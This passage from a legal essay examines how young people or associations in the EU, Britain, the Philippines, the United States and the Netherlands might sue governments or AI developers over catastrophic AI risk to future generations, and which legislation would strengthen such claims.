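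In *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council*, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to climate change on 25 March 2021, the day after the date of the German climate order. The claimants were 36 people from farming and tourism families in five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji, along with an association of young indigenous Sami. They wanted the EU to raise its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 40% to at least 50% to 60%. They argued that each of them was individually concerned because some faced drought and others faced floods or melting snow.

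The Court disagreed, saying that people do not gain standing just because a general danger affects each of them differently (para. 40). Alleging a breach of fundamental rights was not enough either, since general legislation is always likely to affect somebody's rights and the argument would let anyone sue (para. 47). The claimants asked the judges to relax the test for serious breaches, but the judges said they could not set aside conditions in the EU treaties (paras 69–76).

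*The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* points out that the *Plaumann* test is the Court's interpretation of the treaties' words "direct and individual concern". In 2002 one of the Court's advisers, Francis Jacobs, proposed letting people sue over a substantial adverse effect on their interests. The critics seem right that the judges could change the test without any amendment to the treaties. Under the current test, the more people a law endangers, the harder it is for any of them to challenge it. No individual could challenge a law that exposed everyone in the EU to the same risk of extinction.

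The teenagers would also have to attack a later amendment, because the two-month deadline for challenging the 2024 Act passed long ago. If they succeeded in annulling a weak law, they could be left with no law at all. The *Carvalho* claimants had asked, as a fallback, for the targets to stay in force until the EU replaced them. A German court could in principle refer a question about the Act's validity to the EU court in Luxembourg, but the teenagers would first need a case in a German court. Because the Commission itself supervises the most capable models, there may be no German decision for them to challenge.

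Associations may soon find it easier to bring cases in the EU courts. In *Medel*, four associations of judges are challenging the EU's approval of Poland's recovery plan because they think its conditions on judicial independence are too weak. In April 2026 Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice of the European Union that the associations have standing (*Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-555/24 P*, 2026), but her opinion does not bind the Court.

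*An Off-Ramp for the Plaumann Paradox* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains that Ćapeta distinguished associations that exist for their members, such as a trade body, from those that defend a general interest and would have a reason to exist even without members. She would let the second kind sue in their own name if a measure directly affects the interest they defend. This would suit an association for future generations unusually well, because the people whose interests it defends cannot join. But the association would still have to show that the AI Act was the direct source of the danger, and the Commission would answer that companies create the danger and the Act reduces it.

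The Court had apparently not ruled by the end of November 2026, and eucrim's *Case C-555/24 P* lists nothing after the opinion. Lower EU judges still apply the old rules. In January 2026 they denied standing to an Italian patients' association that wanted to challenge the EU's refusal to renew approval of a drug for muscular dystrophy, as Cuatrecasas' *The GCEU denies standing to a patients’ association* (2026) reports.

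### An association goes to Strasbourg

An association could avoid EU law by bringing its case against Britain. The European Court of Human Rights presumes that a state respects the Convention when it merely carries out its EU obligations, and this presumption would protect Germany or France. Britain has left the EU but is still bound by the Convention, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. After trying the British courts, a British association could complain to the European Court that the government has failed to protect people from catastrophic AI risk.

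The association would find the duty more easily than the German teenagers did. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried nearby homes and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The Strasbourg court held that the right to life obliges states to regulate dangerous activities, public or private, through suitable licensing and supervision. This reasoning does not depend on the environment or on climate treaties, so the association could apply it to AI without much difficulty.

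Proof would be harder than in the Istanbul case, where experts had inspected one rubbish tip and described how it might explode. The association would have general warnings and a record of smaller incidents, though the Strasbourg court's lenient test of causation would help.

The association's greatest difficulty would be getting a hearing, because the generous rule on association standing is tied to climate change. The association could cite Ćapeta's opinion, though the Strasbourg court is free to disagree with her. She declined to copy the rule from the Swiss climate case but thought its underlying logic could apply to a dispute about judges, which suggests that the logic is not limited to climate law.

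If the association won, the court would probably declare a violation and let Britain choose its response. The ruling could lead Britain to require risk assessments for DeepMind's work in London. It would not affect companies in California, and later generations would benefit only indirectly.

### Filipino minors sue for the unborn

The Philippines is the only one of these places where a claimant could sue on behalf of the unborn and expect the court to consider the complaint. But the citizen-suit rule covers only environmental laws, so minors worried about AI would need another basis. Their best choice is probably the right to health, which an engineered pandemic would clearly threaten. This right comes just before the environmental clause in the constitution, and the judges linked the two in *Oposa*.

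To bring that claim for the unborn, the minors could rely on what the Supreme Court said about later generations in *Oposa*, or ask the Court to waive the usual standing rules, as it sometimes does for questions of "transcendental importance".

Philippine judges have also been willing to act against a new technology when the evidence was uncertain. Their environmental rules contain a precautionary principle, which lets them give the benefit of the doubt to people's right to a healthy environment when science cannot settle whether an activity causes harm. In *ISAAA v. Greenpeace Southeast Asia* (2015), the Supreme Court used this principle to stop field trials of a genetically modified aubergine. It set that ruling aside in 2016 because the trials had already ended. The minors could argue that AI deserves at least as much caution as a genetically modified crop.

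Winning would achieve very little. The Philippine government could restrict how people use AI at home, but none of the leading developers is there. A judge could not order the government to obtain a treaty from the United States and China. The minors might do better to ask for protection from AI's consequences. If the government had no plan for an engineered outbreak, for example, a court could require the health department to prepare one. That would help Filipinos, including those born later, whatever companies elsewhere did, but it would not help much against extinction.

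### Young Americans sue Washington or their own state

A general complaint that the federal government has not restrained AI companies would almost certainly fail. The injury is too speculative under *Clapper*, the Constitution rarely requires officials to protect people from private companies, and a national plan for AI is the kind of remedy the *Juliana* judges refused to supervise.

Young Americans would have a better chance challenging something the government itself does. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for AI data centres. The government owns the land, so it has a much larger role in these projects than in the European collider. The plaintiffs could argue that federal environmental law requires officials to study the catastrophic risks before signing a lease.

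*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) is a serious obstacle. The Supreme Court let a federal agency approve a railway in Utah without studying the effects of drilling for the oil it would carry, because the drilling was a separate project. The government would argue that the models a tenant trains at Oak Ridge are also a separate project. A neighbour could more easily sue over the data centre's noise or water use, but an order based on those harms would have little to do with extinction. Even a complete victory would only require the department to write a better study.

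State courts are more promising, as *Held* showed in Montana. In 2025 Montana passed the Right to Compute Act, which lets the government restrict the lawful private use of computers only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. New plaintiffs could argue that this law, like the one in *Held*, prevents officials from protecting them, and ask a judge to strike it down.

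Plaintiffs would struggle to connect the law with the danger, because they would have no equivalent of the additional tons of emissions in *Held*. The Right to Compute Act allows necessary restrictions, and Montana has no leading AI developer to restrict. Another difficulty is that the plaintiffs' constitutional right concerns the environment.

The developers are based in California, whose constitution lists obtaining "safety" among people's inalienable rights. But those words describe what people may pursue, and a judge would have to read them very broadly to find that the state has a duty to control private companies.

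### A Dutch association sues a developer

A Dutch association would probably get further in court than any of the other claimants. The collective-action rule that Milieudefensie used against Shell would probably let it sue on behalf of present and future Dutch residents. It would have to show a sufficient link with the Netherlands, which it could do if most of the people it represented lived there.

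Its claim would rest on the unwritten duty of care, which Dutch lawyers often explain through a 1965 case. A deliveryman left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café, and a customer fell in. The Supreme Court considered how likely people were to be careless, how likely an accident was, how serious the injuries might be and how much trouble a precaution would have been. The Hague court applied these factors to climate change in its first *Urgenda* ruling.

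They fit some precautions over AI quite well. Suppose a developer tests agents that can break into computers on a system connected to the internet. Accidents have happened, the consequences could be severe, and disconnecting the test system is a fairly small burden. The association could ask the judge to forbid such tests without asking her to estimate the probability of extinction. If it instead demanded that the developer stop making more capable models, the burden would be enormous and the probability disputed, and the judge would face the same difficulty as the Hague appeal court, which could find no percentage for Shell.

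The developer would reply that it complies with the AI Act, and that a Dutch judge should not add duties that EU legislators chose to leave out. Compliance with public regulation does not always satisfy the duty of care, but the EU wanted uniform rules for AI, so the defence is stronger here than it was for Shell.

Enforcement is the other weakness. A Dutch judge can impose a penalty for each day that a company disobeys, which could be collected from the company's European assets. But American courts rarely enforce foreign injunctions, so a company could keep running the tests in California if it was prepared to pay the penalties or leave the Dutch market. An order against Mistral, a French developer, would be enforceable throughout the EU. The association could therefore enforce an order much more effectively against a European company than against the larger American ones.

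### What an order can reach

Most of these claims face the objection that a national court cannot stop developers in other countries. A common reply is that partial help is still worth having. Both the Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. EPA* and the Strasbourg court accepted this reply for climate change, but it is less convincing for AI. Each ton of carbon dioxide does some harm, so a country that emits less helps a little. With AI, a single developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and restraining a careful company could leave a reckless one in the lead.

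A court can have more influence if it has jurisdiction over something that developers everywhere need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government licenses their export. An association could argue that the government must assess catastrophic AI risk before it grants a licence, relying on the duty that the Strasbourg court described in *Greenpeace Nordic*.

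Stopping Dutch exports of chipmaking machines would affect more of the AI industry than an order against any one developer. But the argument depends on a long chain of events, in which a machine goes to a chipmaker, the chips go to a data centre, and a company the Dutch government has never dealt with trains a model there. The same chips also run hospital computers and weather forecasts. A judge might require the government to consider the risk, but would be very unlikely to stop the exports.

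### Judges without expertise or a mandate

Another objection is that judges do not understand AI and nobody elected them to decide its future. The concern about expertise is easier to answer, because judges already decide whether surgeons operated carelessly with help from expert witnesses, and they can appoint their own experts. They can also ask whether a government considered the evidence and gave reasons, which takes less technical knowledge than deciding whether the government was right.

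It is harder to establish who has the mandate to decide how much risk is acceptable. Science can't determine the acceptable level. Elected politicians may neglect future people because they can't vote, but politicians also choose most judges, and future people can't remove a judge who decides wrongly. Judges' only advantage is that they don't depend on winning the next election.

Judges can sometimes apply a standard that a government or company has already set for itself. In 2020 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down parts of an amendment that weakened forest protection, partly because it contradicted the country's own non-binding forestry strategy. A judge could similarly hold a government to its AI strategy, or a company to its published safety policy. This answers the objection fairly well, since the judge would be enforcing a standard that someone else chose. But it works only until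 the strategy or policy is withdrawn, and a company that expects judges to enforce its safety policy has a reason to promise less.

### Two sides speaking for the same people

A developer can also claim to speak for future generations. It can argue that AI will cure diseases and make energy cheap, and that an order delaying it would harm the people the claimant says she wants to protect. The Philippines has already faced this problem. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals, acting out of caution, ordered a halt to the commercial growing of Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to reduce a vitamin deficiency that can blind children. The order may have left some children worse off.

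The objection is strongest on behalf of people who are alive now. Suppose medicines from AI research would save a million lives a year from 2035, and a court order delays them by five years. Five million people would die who could have been saved. Someone born in 2150 would get the same medicines either way, so she loses little from the delay and gains a great deal if it prevents human extinction. A temporary delay therefore mostly creates a conflict between the interests of living people and those of later generations. A permanent ban would also deprive her of the medicines.

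Some delays would be justified even if only people alive today counted. With eight billion people at risk, a delay that leads to five million deaths would still save more living people than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 in 1,600. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom also counted future people and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. No court would accept his arithmetic as a basis for an injunction, but it shows how heavily the case for delay depends on whether judges count possible people.

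A developer has a better argument if delay is dangerous, for example because AI might help prevent a natural pandemic or another catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner's working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) uses an economic model to argue that faster growth can shorten the dangerous period because richer societies spend more on safety. If so, people born in 2150 might want faster development too. The argument is weaker if the fastest-growing technology is the one causing the danger.

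A judge could respond by appointing separate representatives, as family courts sometimes do when siblings have conflicting interests. One lawyer would argue for caution on behalf of later generations, and another for the benefits they might lose. This would make the hearing fairer, but neither lawyer could ask her clients what they wanted. The conflict is also a reason to prefer narrow orders. A ban on testing hacking agents online, for example, would delay very few cures, so the judge would hardly need to decide who represents people living in 2150.

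### What legislation could add

A legislature could solve several of these problems in advance, starting with who may sue. The best-known official for future generations is the Welsh commissioner, whose office dates from a 2015 Act. New Humanist's *Fighting for the rights of future generations* reports that Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, described herself as "the conscience" for people who will live in Wales in the future. It calls the cancellation of a 14-mile motorway her first success, though cost was also a reason for cancelling it.

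Howe had to rely on persuasion. The commissioner can advise public bodies, review their conduct and make recommendations, which they must take reasonable steps to follow unless they have a good reason not to. The 2015 Act does not expressly let the commissioner sue. Wales had given its Welsh Language Commissioner that power four years earlier, so the omission looks deliberate. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let a challenge to a school closure go ahead under the Act, because she thought its duties were too general for a court to enforce. To sue effectively over AI, the commissioner would need a clear power to sue and a duty specific enough for a court to enforce.

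Hungary's deputy ombudsman for future generations comes somewhat closer, since he can propose that the chief ombudsman take a law to the Constitutional Court, though he cannot do so himself. These offices are also easy to weaken. Hungary's was independent until 2012, and Israel let a similar post in its parliament lapse after 2006. A commissioner with the power to sue would represent future people better than a self-appointed claimant, because she would have staff and a public duty to weigh competing interests. However, she would depend on the government she might have to sue.

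A citizen-suit clause, which lets any member of the public enforce a statute, avoids that dependence. The Philippine rule for environmental law could serve as a model. A federal clause would help less in the United States, because the statute in *Lujan* let "any person" sue, and the Supreme Court still required plaintiffs to show an injury. States have more freedom. California's law on catastrophic AI risk lets only the attorney general seek penalties, but the legislature could extend enforcement to private groups. That might invite trivial suits like those that led voters to pass Proposition 64.

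A duty to assess long-term risk would help claimants more with proof. If developers had to estimate the risk before training a more capable model, a claimant could use the estimate as evidence or show that the company had not made one. Judges are used to checking whether an assessment is complete. However, companies might produce long documents and carry on as before, a familiar complaint about environmental studies.

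A judge could not use any of these to decide how much risk is too much. A legislature could set a limit, as the Netherlands has done for floods. Since 2017, Dutch law has aimed to limit the yearly risk of drowning in a flood to 1 in 100,000 by 2050 for each resident behind the main flood defences. Engineers can estimate flood risk reasonably well, but nobody can yet estimate AI risk that well. Even so, a rough statutory limit would provide much of what the young Germans' complaint lacks, and would leave the choice to legislators, whom voters can remove.

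Alemanno warns that new laws and scattered institutions are not enough unless all public authorities take the long term into account. That seems right for AI, where each reform would fix only part of a claim.

| Hypothetical claim | Weakest element | Legislation that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Young Germans challenge weak AI rules | Duty: no number or legal limit that makes later restrictions unavoidable | An EU limit on catastrophic risk, which associations could enforce |
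| An association takes Britain to Strasbourg | Plaintiff: the rule on association standing is tied to climate change | A British commissioner or citizen-suit clause, so that the case could succeed at home |
| Filipino minors sue for the unborn | Reach: no leading developer is in the Philippines | An international agreement; a domestic law could only require preparation |
| Young Americans sue the federal government | Duty: little obligation to protect people from private companies | A federal statute that requires an agency to limit the risk |
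| Young Americans sue their own state | Proof: hard to link one state's law to a catastrophe | A state duty to assess long-term risk |
| A Dutch association sues a developer | Reach: the order is hard to enforce in the United States | EU-wide precautions as a condition of selling AI in Europe |
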